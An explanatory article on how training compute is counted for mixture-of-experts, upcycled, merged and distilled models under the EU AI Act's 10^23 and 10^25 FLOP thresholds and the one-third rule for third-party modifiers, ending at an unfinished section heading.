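# Cumulative training compute for upcycled, merged and third-party-modified mixture-of-experts models

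## How training compute is counted for sparse models, and the EU thresholds it triggers

Cumulative training compute is the total computation used to produce an AI model, including what earlier developers used to train any weights (the numbers a model learns) that the newest developer started from. Lawmakers use it as a rough proxy for how capable a model is likely to be, partly because a company can estimate it before testing the model. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, ties its strictest duties for model developers to such a figure. California and New York also have laws that use compute counts.

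A company that trains one conventional model from scratch can calculate its cumulative training compute in a few lines of arithmetic. The calculation is harder for mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, because they hold far more parameters than they use for each token. It is harder still when one developer builds an MoE model from another developer's model.

### Operations, parameters and tokens

The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A language model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that it multiplies with its input. It processes text as tokens, which are pieces about as long as a short word. During training, the developer's computers run text through the model, compare its prediction of each next token with the actual one, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error.

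In the forward pass, which produces the guess, each parameter multiplies one incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per token. The backward pass then works out how the error depends on each parameter, and how it depends on each number that came into the layer. Each of those calculations costs another two operations per parameter, so the backward pass takes four. Six operations per parameter per token gives the standard estimate:

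C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6PD, where C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. One of the worked cases in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, for which 6 × 3.8×10^9 × 3.3×10^12 comes to about 7.5×10^22 FLOP.

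The formula leaves out part of the compute used for attention, the step that brings information from earlier tokens into the current one. The omitted part grows with the length of the input. The Commission treats it as negligible if the number of parameters is far larger than one twelfth of the number of input tokens, a test that any billion-parameter model easily passes. The 2020 scaling-law paper by Kaplan and colleagues, which the Commission cites for the formula, instead compares the width of the model's internal vectors with one twelfth of the input tokens. This test is much stricter, so a developer who trains on very long documents would do well to count attention separately.

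Developers can also calculate training compute from hardware use. They multiply the number of chips by the seconds the chips ran, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they reached. One of the Commission's cases took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, which peak at 989 trillion operations per second. At an assumed 50% utilisation, that makes about 6.5×10^23 FLOP.

### Experts, routers and active parameters

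Most language models today are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer contains an attention step and a feed-forward network, a block of parameters that processes each token separately. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the single feed-forward network in some or all of its layers with several parallel ones, called experts. A router, a small network trained along with the rest of the model, scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer then combines their outputs.

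The remaining experts do nothing for that token. They carry out no multiplications on the forward pass, and since they had no part in the output, the backward pass skips them too. The active parameters are the ones that do work on a given token: the chosen experts plus the parts that every token shares, such as attention. The total parameters are everything the model holds. Total size decides how much memory the model needs, but the arithmetic follows the active parameters. (The routine that adjusts the parameters does touch every expert, but only once per batch, and a batch can contain millions of tokens, so its share of the cost is tiny.)

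Take an MoE model with 1 trillion total parameters and 32 billion active ones, and suppose its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens.

- By active parameters: 6 × 3.2×10^10 × 1.5×10^13 ≈ 2.9×10^24 FLOP
- By total parameters: 6 × 10^12 × 1.5×10^13 = 9×10^25 FLOP

Counting total parameters gives a compute figure about 31 times higher than counting active parameters, and the main EU threshold, 10^25 FLOP, lies between the two results. The developer could train the model on about 52 trillion tokens in total before crossing the threshold if only active parameters count, but the model would have crossed it before 1.7 trillion tokens if all parameters count.

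The AI Act fairly clearly calls for the smaller number, 2.9×10^24 FLOP. Article 51(2) refers to the computation used for training, "measured in floating point operations", and most of the 9×10^25 operations in the second line never took place. The chip-hours used would confirm this. At the speed and utilisation in the Commission's H100 case, 2.9×10^24 FLOP takes about 1.6 million chip-hours, while 9×10^25 would take about 51 million.

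The European Commission's guidelines also lead to counting active parameters, but indirectly. They offer the 6PD formula, with P as the total number of parameters, only for "some dense" large language models. For neural networks in general, the rule is to multiply the number of full passes made in training by the number of operations in one full pass. A full pass through an MoE model contains only the operations of the active parameters, so this rule gives the active count. But the terms "mixture of experts" and "active parameters" do not appear in the guidelines, and a reader who applies the formula and misses the word "dense" will overstate the compute of a very sparse model many times over. The Commission lets providers use any method that is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, a margin that a thirtyfold error far exceeds.

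So far the sum covers a single training run, but many sparse models result from several. In sparse upcycling, a developer copies parts of a finished dense model into several experts and continues training. A developer can also combine experts that were trained as separate models, or merge whole models by combining their weights into one set, with little or no further training. A third party can also further train a released MoE model without the original developer's involvement. In all of these cases, the final run may be a small part of the computation that produced the model, so the estimate depends on how much of the inherited compute is counted.

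### The two thresholds

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. That is hard for a company to check, so the Commission added an indicative criterion in its guidelines. A model meets it if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech), or images or video from text.

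The Commission chose a threshold of 10^23 FLOP because developers typically spend about that much compute on a model with one billion parameters and a large amount of data. Its eight unnamed reference models have between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters and took between 7.5×10^22 and 6.5×10^23 FLOP to train. The working paper released for public consultation in April 2025 had proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of that paper with the final text. The Commission explains in a footnote that several of its original reference models came from academic groups and research non-profits, and that it no longer considered these representative.

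The 10^23 FLOP threshold is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside the definition even at 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model can meet the definition with less than 10^23.

A provider, meaning the company or body that develops a general-purpose AI model (or has one developed) and places it on the EU market under its own name, has a fixed set of duties, which the European Commission lists on its question-and-answer page:

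- keep technical documentation for the authorities, including the computational resources used in training;
- give documentation to companies that build the model into their own systems;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content;
- if based outside the EU, appoint a representative there.

Providers of genuinely free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties and from appointing a representative, but they must still have a copyright policy and provide the summary.

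Article 51(2) of the Act sets the upper threshold at 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute. A general-purpose AI model above this threshold is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and is therefore classified as a model with systemic risk. In addition to the ordinary duties, its provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The open-source exemptions do not apply to these models.

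The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as part of this class if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

For a model without systemic risk, training compute includes only the computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters. The 10^25 test uses the cumulative total, which also includes work such as generating synthetic training data and, where a model builds on existing weights, the compute used to produce those weights. Under the Commission's rule of thumb, a third party that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

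The trillion-parameter model above is well past 10^23 FLOP whether compute is calculated from active or total parameters. If it can generate text and handle a wide range of tasks, its provider has the ordinary duties under either method. Whether the systemic-risk duties also apply depends on which parameter count is used.

### Notification and rebuttal

Under Article 52(1), a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest within two weeks, after its model meets the 10^25 threshold or it becomes known that the model will meet it. The two weeks can therefore start well before training reaches 10^25. Companies allocate their chips long in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate cumulative compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, they should notify the Commission then. If it is below, they should keep monitoring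 actual and expected compute use throughout the model's life, since later training by the same provider adds to the same model's total.

In the notification, the provider gives the estimate in FLOP to two significant figures and describes the method, including any approximations. For an MoE model, the method matters as much as the number, because the number alone doesn't show which parameter count was used. A provider that fails to notify the Commission risks a fine, and the Commission can still designate the model.

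A model above the threshold is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, but Article 52(2) lets the provider contest this by submitting arguments with its notification. The provider bears the burden of proof and can use benchmark results or forecasts based on scaling trends as evidence. The European Commission strongly advises adding anything else that bears on capability. Its examples include model architecture and number of parameters, so a provider can also explain how sparse its model is. The Commission also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold, so a provider that mistakenly reported 9×10^25 FLOP would start from a much worse position than one that reported a figure just over the threshold.

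The Commission will not accept that a model escapes the class because its provider has mitigated the risks, since it reasons that the risks still exist and still need managing. "Most advanced" refers to the frontier at the time of notification, which keeps moving. In principle, this favours a provider whose model only just passes 10^25 in a year when the leading models use far more.

Filing arguments does not suspend any duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties have applied since the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the systemic-risk duties end when the provider hears of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the underlying facts change substantially.

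### The rules as of December 2026

The duties for providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, require changes or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever its headquarters, and the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

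The guidelines, including the 10^23 figure and the counting rules above, are not binding. They set out how the Commission interprets the Act and will enforce it, but only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation. The 10^25 figure has a firmer legal basis because it is in the Act itself.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act but left both thresholds unchanged. It entered into force on 27 July 2026. It mostly concerns high-risk AI systems and postpones the rules for them to December 2027 and August 2028. Its only change to Chapter V, the part of the Act on general-purpose AI models, is to Article 56(6) on codes of practice, where it removes the Commission's power to give a code general validity through an implementing act. The law firm Steptoe also concludes, in *EU AI Act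 amendments enter into force*, that the regulation neither suspends nor defers the duties for general-purpose models.

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without new legislation. Article 51(3) lets it do so by delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or Council objects, and the 2026 regulation leaves that power in place. In August 2025, MLex reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. It also reported that the Commission would present its plan for an update to member states that September. An internal Commission note listed the threshold review among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to an update,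 although tens of models looked set to pass 10^25 within months.

No delegated act changing the figure and no revised guidelines have surfaced since then, but the April report is the latest to address the question directly. A provider near the threshold should check with the Commission before relying on 10^25. Even a delegated act adopted in autumn 2026 might not be in force yet, because Parliament and the Council have three months to object and can extend that period by another three.

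## What the European Commission counts when a model starts from existing weights

The AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold applies to the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train a model, but none of the Act's articles defines that amount. Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, comes closest to a definition. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals create no duties by themselves. Under recital 111, the total includes the compute for pre-training, fine-tuning, generating synthetic data and other work meant to make the model more capable before its release.

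The recital does not mention weights taken from an earlier model. The European Commission dealt with those in Annex A.1 of its July 2025 guidelines. (The official download page, with the text in 24 languages, is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). At least one copy in circulation has cross-references that are a few paragraphs out, so it is safer to cite the guidelines by section.)

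As a general rule, the Commission wants providers to count all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". This is slightly wider than the recital. The provider's intention no longer matters, and the count continues after deployment, because the Commission also expects providers to monitor their compute throughout the model's life. The recital mentions only the period before deployment, but that looks like a weak reason for a provider to exclude later training, because the recital lists what the total "includes", which doesn't imply that the list is complete.

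### What goes into the total

The European Commission counts any compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, whether in pre-training or later fine-tuning. All operations count equally, so an 8-bit multiplication counts as much as a 32-bit one. Operations on frozen inherited weights count too. The error signal usually has to pass back through the frozen layers to reach the trainable ones, so a frozen parameter still requires about four operations per token, compared with six for a trainable one.

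If synthetic data is not publicly accessible, the provider must count the forward passes that generated it, including those for discarded samples. In the Commission's example, a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute for all 100 counts, because the provider needed all of them to find those 10. Generating the data can easily take more compute than training on it. A forward pass takes about two operations per active parameter per token, so keeping one sample in ten takes about 20 operations per active parameter for each token kept. Training a model of the same size on that token takes about six.

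The rule that matters most for sparse models built from earlier ones concerns existing weights. If a provider merges or averages the weights of several models, or uses existing weights as the starting values of a new one, the compute that trained those weights goes into the cumulative total. The Commission makes no exception for weights that are old, free to download or from another company. Suppose a company downloads a model trained with 9×10^24 FLOP and trains it with 2×10^24 more. The result has 1.1×10^25 FLOP of cumulative compute, even though the company paid for less than a fifth of it. (Whether the company also takes on a provider's duties is a separate question, which the one-third rule addresses.)

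*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) treats inherited compute differently. It proposes that a developer count all of its project's costs but leave out the compute used to create open resources that already existed. The same company would then report only 2×10^24 FLOP.

The Commission's rule is also hard to apply when the first developer never published its training compute. The Commission provides substitute figures for the one-third rule in such cases, but Annex A.1 gives none for the cumulative total. The new provider has to estimate the earlier run's compute from public information, such as the parameter count and the number of training tokens, and describe its approximations if it notifies the Commission.

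### What stays out

The Commission gives six examples of compute that a provider need not include, and warns that the list may change as the technology evolves:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses);
- work that improves the model only through what people learn from it, such as exploratory research and failed synthetic data experiments;
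- training the parent model in distillation, where a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher";
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning;
- recomputing intermediate results to save memory.

The exemption for research is large. Epoch AI, a research group, examined spending at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax and found that final training runs made up a small share of each company's research and development compute. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, a measurement guide from an industry body, also leaves out discarded branches of a model, on the grounds that the final model does not explicitly include any information from them. This is a reasonable way to compare finished models, though it gives little indication of what a company spent to develop them.

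The line between a failed experiment and a discarded sample is less clear. If a provider generates a million documents and keeps a tenth of them, the compute for all million counts, but if it tries a recipe, dislikes the results and deletes everything, none of that compute does. A provider that tries ten recipes and keeps the output of one could fall into either category. The most natural reading is that generation counts if some of its output reached the training set, but the Commission doesn't spell this out.

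Recomputation can inflate compute estimates based on chip-hours. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. Redoing the whole forward pass raises the total from six operations per parameter per token to eight. A provider whose utilisation figure includes this extra work would overstate its compute by a third. The excess would be a quarter of the reported figure, which takes up most of the Commission's 30% error margin.

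The margin applies to the whole sum, including the inherited part, so if a provider reports 8×10^24 FLOP, the true total may be as high as 1.04×10^25 FLOP. The Commission does not ask the provider to notify on that basis, because notification depends on the estimate, but it expects the provider to document its method, assumptions and uncertainties. The margin allows for imprecise measurement but does not cover the omission of an entire ancestor model.

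### Two meanings of "training compute"

Under Annex A.1, only compute that directly updates parameters counts towards the 10^23 FLOP threshold, while the 10^25 FLOP threshold applies to the cumulative total.

A single model can therefore have two correct compute figures. If a provider uses 8×10^22 FLOP for training and another 4×10^22 to generate private synthetic data, the model's cumulative compute is 1.2×10^23 FLOP. But only the 8×10^22 FLOP of training counts toward the 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models, because generating data doesn't update parameters, so the model falls below the criterion.

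It is less clear whether inherited compute counts towards 10^23. The Commission's sentence about existing weights refers only to the cumulative total, so on a literal reading inherited compute does not count. But this would have strange results for a developer that builds on its own work. If a developer trained a dense model with 1.5×10^23 FLOP and then turned it into an MoE model with a further 3×10^22, counting only the second run would mean that the larger MoE model missed the criterion its dense predecessor had met.

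Section 2.2 of the guidelines gives a basis for adding the two runs together. The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with the large pre-training run, and it counts anything the same provider later does to that model, or has done on its behalf, as part of the same model. On this reading, both runs updated the parameters of one model, and the total is 1.8×10^23 FLOP. This is an inference, since the guidelines do not mention upcycling, but it fits the Commission's stated intention to read "model" broadly.

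The lifecycle argument does not apply when the weights come from someone else, because the Commission says that different considerations apply to modifications by another actor. If the original is already a general-purpose model, the one-third rule applies instead. Smaller originals are left in a gap. For example, a company might download a model trained with 9×10^22 FLOP and add 2×10^22. Each amount is below the 10^23 criterion, but their sum exceeds it. The wording suggests that the original compute does not count towards the criterion, since the Commission addresses inherited weights only under the cumulative total, though one could argue that the first developer's run did update the parameters that the new model contains. In practice the company should look at what its model can do, because the criterion is only indicative and an unusually versatile model is in scope even if it falls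 below it.

### Copies, shared ancestors and borrowed layers

Inherited compute counts toward the 10^25 FLOP threshold, but the Commission does not say how to add it up when the same weights appear more than once. If a developer uses 4×10^24 FLOP to train a dense model and then copies its feed-forward networks into eight experts per layer, the inherited compute could be 4×10^24 FLOP, or 3.2×10^25 if the whole run is counted once for each expert. The second figure would put the model over the threshold before any further training.

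The wording supports counting the run once. Article 51(2) concerns computation used for training, and Annex A.1 adds the compute that trained the existing weights. The developer performed 4×10^24 operations, and copying the resulting weights adds none. The total would be 3.2×10^25 if the developer had trained eight separate models at 4×10^24 operations each. The text is enough to support this reading, although the Commission has not published an example with copied experts.

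The same reasoning applies when several models share an ancestor. Suppose a developer makes two specialised versions of that dense model, spends 2×10^23 FLOP on each and merges them. Adding up the full history of each version gives 8.4×10^24 FLOP, but this counts the original 4×10^24 twice, and the computation actually performed was 4.4×10^24. The Commission does not address this case either, so counting the ancestor once is an inference, though a strong one. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends counting a shared base model once and then adding the compute unique to each branch.

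It is harder to decide how much compute to count when a developer reuses only part of the dense model, such as 12 of its 48 layers. The Commission counts discarded synthetic samples because the provider needed them to get the ones it kept. The same reasoning would count the full 4×10^24 FLOP used to train the dense model, because the 12 layers were trained as part of the complete network. The other 36 layers helped produce each prediction, and the error signal passed through many of them. The developer could still argue that only a quarter of the compute, about 10^24 FLOP, trained the weights it kept, since the 12 layers hold roughly a quarter of the parameters.

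That logic becomes implausible when a developer reuses very little of a model. A developer that reuses only the token embedding table would have to count the compute from the entire earlier training run, although the table accounts for little of what the earlier model could do. The text does not specify how much reuse requires counting the whole run. A cautious provider would count it whenever it reuses a substantial part of the network, and would explain any smaller figure in its documentation.

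Inherited compute can go back more than one generation. If model C starts from model B, which started from model A, the cumulative total for C should include the compute used to train A, since that training helped produce the weights C inherited. The total should also include the compute used to generate private synthetic data for training A or B, under the general rule that everything contributing to capabilities counts. However, the developer of C may be unable to find out how much data the earlier developers generated and discarded.

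Providers can raise such questions with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The office has published answers on thresholds and modified models, according to *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* by CADE, a digital-policy project. CADE also reports that the office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects these to intensify after August 2026, with formal powers available if they fail.

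### How the Joint Research Centre study would count

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, published the study by Erben and colleagues as one of six by outside experts, with a notice that the contents do not represent the Commission's position. It is still useful for interpreting the guidelines because its authors discuss cases the Commission left out and explain their reasoning.

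They start from inclusion by default. All computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the final deployed model counts, and a developer may leave something out only if it makes no such contribution. For doubtful cases they propose two questions:

1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs that are specific to this model and depend on its current state?

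Compute counts if the answer to either question is yes. The second question covers methods such as self-play. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned from games against itself. It used about 5.4×10^13 FLOP to search for each move and about 10^11 FLOP to train on the result, so counting only the training updates would miss more than 99% of the compute. The search counts under the second question because the positions it produced were useful mainly to the version of the program that was learning at the time.

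The test works less well for ordinary synthetic data. The same generated documents can be used to train any number of models, so the authors would exclude the compute used to generate them. They acknowledge that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The Commission followed the recital on this point, at least for data that is not public.

The study also recommends that developers estimate compute both from hardware use and from parameters and tokens, then average the two results. In the 23 cases examined, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4. Section 2 of the study calls for a geometric mean and Annex 1 for a harmonic mean, but the two means are almost the same when the estimates differ by that factor. Developers would not need to track minor operations in detail if together they make up less than 20% of the total. The Commission adopted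 neither recommendation. It lets providers choose one method and sets the 30% margin instead.

The study says that only active parameters count for MoE models, which the guidelines do not state explicitly. For an MoE model built from existing models, it suggests counting only the training compute of the largest constituent. If a developer combines ten models as experts, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, the count would be 10^25 FLOP rather than the sum of 10^26. The study reasons that such a model draws on capabilities its parts already had and does not necessarily gain new ones, much like an ensemble, in which several separate models answer together.

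| Compute | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merged models | Shared base once, plus each model's own compute | All compute behind the merged weights; nothing explicit on shared bases |
| MoE built from several existing models | Largest single model | All compute behind the existing weights |
| Generating reusable synthetic data | Out | In, unless the data is public |
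| Training a teacher model | Out | Out |
| Running a frozen teacher during training | In | Not addressed directly |

The maximum rule does not fit well with the rest of the study, which adds up the separate compute of merged models even though it accepts that merging, too, gives diminishing returns. It is hard to see why ten models should all count when a developer averages their weights, but only the largest should count when the developer keeps them side by side as experts, where more of what each learned is likely to survive. The study notes that a developer could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. It found no evidence of this and uses the maximum for practicality, but adds that regulators may have to switch to the sum if developers exploit the rule.

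The guidelines are hard to reconcile with the maximum rule, which counts only the largest earlier training run. Annex A.1 refers to the training compute behind the weights that went into the model and does not say that the provider may leave out smaller runs. If a dense checkpoint trained with 4×10^24 FLOP is copied into eight experts, however, the maximum and the sum are the same because there is only one earlier run.

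### Reused weights and distilled knowledge

Annex A.1 distinguishes between starting from a model's weights and learning from its outputs. Suppose a teacher with 400 billion active parameters took 5×10^25 FLOP to train, and a student with 30 billion parameters is trained on 5 trillion tokens, which takes 9×10^23 FLOP. If the developer initialised the student with weights cut from the teacher, the cumulative total is about 5.1×10^25 FLOP and the student is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. If the student started with random weights and learned to reproduce the teacher's predictions, the teacher's 5×10^25 FLOP is not counted.

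Some of the teacher's compute may still count, because the Commission excludes the compute used to train a parent model but not the compute used to run it. Running this teacher once over the 5 trillion tokens takes about 4×10^24 FLOP. If the developer generates private training data this way, that compute seems to count under the rule on synthetic data, which brings the student's total to 4.9×10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues also count a frozen teacher's inference but not its training. Either way, the student stays below 10^25 FLOP.

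The Commission excludes public synthetic data because a provider may not be able to tell it apart from other public data. It gives no reason for excluding teachers, and its general rule seems to require counting them, since developers use a teacher for what it contributes to the student's capabilities.

Weights carry the results of earlier training directly into the new model, whereas a student model has to learn through its own training. This could justify treating the two differently under a definition based on parameter updates, but the Commission's definition is based on capabilities. Developers can also use one teacher for many students, which might be a reason not to attribute its training compute to any single student. But developers can also build many models from a released checkpoint, and the Commission counts the checkpoint's training compute.

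A better reason is that a teacher model's compute is hard to trace. A developer that buys answers from another company's model usually can't know how much compute went into training it. Erben and colleagues cite UltraFeedback, a public dataset for training models on preferences that drew on 17 models, to show how hard it would be to assign each teacher's compute to the student. This reason is weaker when one company owns both models, because it knows how much compute it used to train the teacher. The same problem also affects some downloaded weights, whose training compute may be just as hard to trace.

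It is also unclear how to count compute when a company distils its own model. The exclusion, which applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", would let the company leave out the teacher's training. But Section 2.2 lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to separate one model from the next, and treats a provider's later development of a model as part of the same lifecycle. A small model distilled from the same company's large one could therefore legally be the same model as its teacher. In that case, the teacher's training updated the model's parameters and has to count. If the teacher is above 10^25 FLOP, the student could then fall in the systemic-risk class.

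Erben and colleagues warn that every definition of cumulative compute encourages designs that comply on paper but defeat the definition's purpose. Counting all the compute behind merged models could discourage developers from merging, a useful technique, because the models' compute adds up faster than their capabilities. Excluding particular techniques also makes the total harder to check, because hardware records cannot separate the operations of different processes on the same chip.

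A developer near 10^25 FLOP has an incentive to distil a strong model instead of starting from its weights. Distillation is already practical for companies behind the frontier, which, as Epoch AI points out, can train on data that leading models generate. The Commission can still designate a distilled model if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, but it would have to find the model on its own, because the lower compute figure would not trigger a notification.

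## The one-third rule for third parties that modify a model

A company that builds on someone else's weights has to count the compute used to produce them, but that alone doesn't make it responsible for the resulting model. The AI Act puts its duties on providers. Recital 97 allows for models that a company modifies or fine-tunes "into new models", but the Act doesn't specify when that company becomes a provider. Under Section 3.2 of the European Commission's guidelines, it becomes one only if it changes the model significantly. As a rough guide, a change is significant if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

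### Who counts as a modifier

A downstream modifier is an actor that changes a general-purpose model without being its original provider or working on that provider's behalf. Fine-tuning is one way to modify a model, and an actor can be a modifier whether or not it also builds the model into a product. If the original developer hires a contractor to continue the training, the contractor's work counts as the developer's own. If a bank hires the same contractor to retrain a model the bank has downloaded, the bank is probably the provider, because the Act's definition covers anyone who has a model developed and markets it under their own name. The European Commission says in its AI Act FAQ that it decides case by case under whose authority a company trained a model, and that contracts are part of the evidence.

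Many companies fine-tune a model through an API, a connection to the developer's servers. They send training examples, and the developer runs the training and keeps the resulting weights. The guidelines list, in a footnote, control over the weights as a potentially important factor in deciding who modified the model. On that basis, the developer would usually count as the modifier of its own model, and the customer would not have to calculate any training compute. A company that downloads open weights and trains them on rented chips would usually count as the modifier, because it controls the resulting weights.

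A modifier can be a provider only if it also places the model on the EU market. Publishing the weights or selling access there counts as doing so. Internal use can also count if it is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

A company can also become a model's provider without modifying the model. If a developer releases a model outside the EU and clearly rules out its use in the EU, but another company builds it into a system and sells that system there, the Commission treats the second company as the model's provider, with no compute threshold.

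### A significant change and a third of the compute

The change has to affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission takes this idea from its Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product law. Under the guide, a product may count as new after an overhaul meant to change its performance, purpose or type. Few companies could measure a change in generality, so the one-third criterion gives them a quantity to calculate instead.

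The criterion is only indicative. A company that passes a third could argue that it changed little because it merely trained on more of the same data, and a company far below a third could still have changed the model significantly. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* warns that a compute test may miss modifications that alter a model's behaviour and risks with little compute, and Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, reads the guidelines as calling for a case-by-case assessment. The European Commission's question-and-answer page about the guidelines is more reassuring. It says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and equates those circumstances with passing a third, but the page is no more binding than the guidelines. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, sensibly advises modifiers to record why they fall below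 a third.

If the original model does not have systemic risk, only operations that directly update parameters count towards the modifier's share. Suppose the original took 6×10^24 FLOP to train, and the modifier uses 1.5×10^24 for training and another 10^24 to generate private synthetic data. Counting only the training gives 25%, which is below the one-third threshold, while counting both would give 42%. The wording supports the lower figure. If the original has systemic risk, its training compute is the cumulative total, and the modifier should presumably count its own synthetic data as well.

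When a modification uses close to one-third of the original model's compute, the estimates may be too rough to show whether it crosses the threshold. The Commission accepts an error of 30%, so a developer that reports 10^24 FLOP may have used anything from 7×10^23 to 1.3×10^24. A modification of 3×10^23 FLOP would then be between 23% and 43% of the original.

### The original provider

The one-third rule does not apply to the company that trained the original model, because its later training is part of the same model's lifecycle, however much compute it uses. Orrick's comparison of the draft and final guidelines notes that the final version makes this explicit. If a developer trains a model with 3×10^24 FLOP and later adds another 3×10^24, it still has one model and updates its documentation, whereas an outside company that added the same amount would be the provider of a new model.

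The Commission explains in its FAQ that developers often make small changes to a model after release and sometimes sell a heavily retrained model under a new name, and that it is hard to draw a line between the two. For legal certainty, it treats all versions that one provider derives from the same large pre-training run as the same model "for now". A version released in 2026 may therefore legally be the same model as one that was on the market before 2 August 2025, in which case the provider has until 2 August 2027 to comply.

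This could favour a developer that turns its own dense model into an MoE model. If it released the dense model in June 2025 and the MoE version a year later, the extra time would seem to cover both. An outside company that built the same MoE model and passed the one-third threshold would be placing a new model on the market, and would apparently have to comply at once. The developer's claim to extra time for the MoE version is uncertain, though, because the guidelines describe a large pre-training run as the foundational run on a large amount of data that builds a model's general capabilities, and a second run over trillions of tokens might also fit that description.

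### When nobody knows the original's compute

The criterion depends on the original model's training compute, which many developers do not disclose. A modifier that cannot be expected to know this figure and cannot estimate it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is 3.3×10^24 FLOP if the original is a model with systemic risk and 3.3×10^22 FLOP if it is not. Fixed amounts like these were the main test in the April 2025 draft, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*.

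The substitutes equal a third of the original model's compute only if that model just reached its threshold. For a model trained with 5×10^25 FLOP, a third is 1.7×10^25, but the substitute is 3.3×10^24, under 7% of the original compute. The gap can be much wider for ordinary models, because their compute ranges over two orders of magnitude. The earlier MoE model with 32 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needed 2.9×10^24 FLOP. A modifier that knows this figure can train on 5 trillion tokens before reaching a third, while one that neither knows it nor can work it out reaches the substitute after about 170 billion.

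So an estimate is usually worth making, and the guidelines require one where it is possible. For open weights, the modifier can read the number of active parameters from the published architecture and needs only the number of training tokens. A lower bound might also be enough, although the Commission does not discuss this. If the modifier can show that the original took at least 3×10^24 FLOP, then its own 5×10^23 FLOP is at most 17% of the original's compute. A modifier also needs to know whether the original carries systemic risk, since the two substitutes differ by a factor of 100.

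### What a new provider has to do

If the modified model is ordinary, the new provider is responsible only for its own changes, in line with recital 109 of the Act. It can limit its technical documentation to the modification, and its copyright policy and public training summary to the data it added. A provider based outside the EU needs a representative in the EU. The exemptions for open-source models apply on the usual conditions.

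If the original was already classified as a model with systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities too, and its new provider must notify the Commission and take on all the systemic-risk duties. The Commission applies these duties to the whole model, not just the modification. It reasons that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risks, so the original risk assessment would not cover those changes. Assessing the modification in isolation would be hard anyway, because a dangerous ability may depend on both the new training and the old weights.

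A modifier that stays below the one-third threshold has no provider duties, but someone still has to document the modification. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) finds nothing in the Act or the guidelines that assigns this task, and infers that the original provider remains responsible, even for training it had no part in. The law firm suggests that providers use contracts to obtain reports, audit rights and indemnities from licensees. This is much less practical for open weights, which anyone can download and modify without the provider's knowledge. A developer that sets strict licence terms could also lose its open-source exemptions, although the Commission tolerates proportionate restrictions for safety.

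Orrick also sees a possible exception, based on the Blue Guide, if the licensee markets the modified model under its own name or trademark. Companies usually rename the models they modify, so a broad exception would make the one-third rule mostly irrelevant. It also seems inconsistent with the guidelines, which make a modifier a provider "only if" the change is significant.

### Why the threshold is relative

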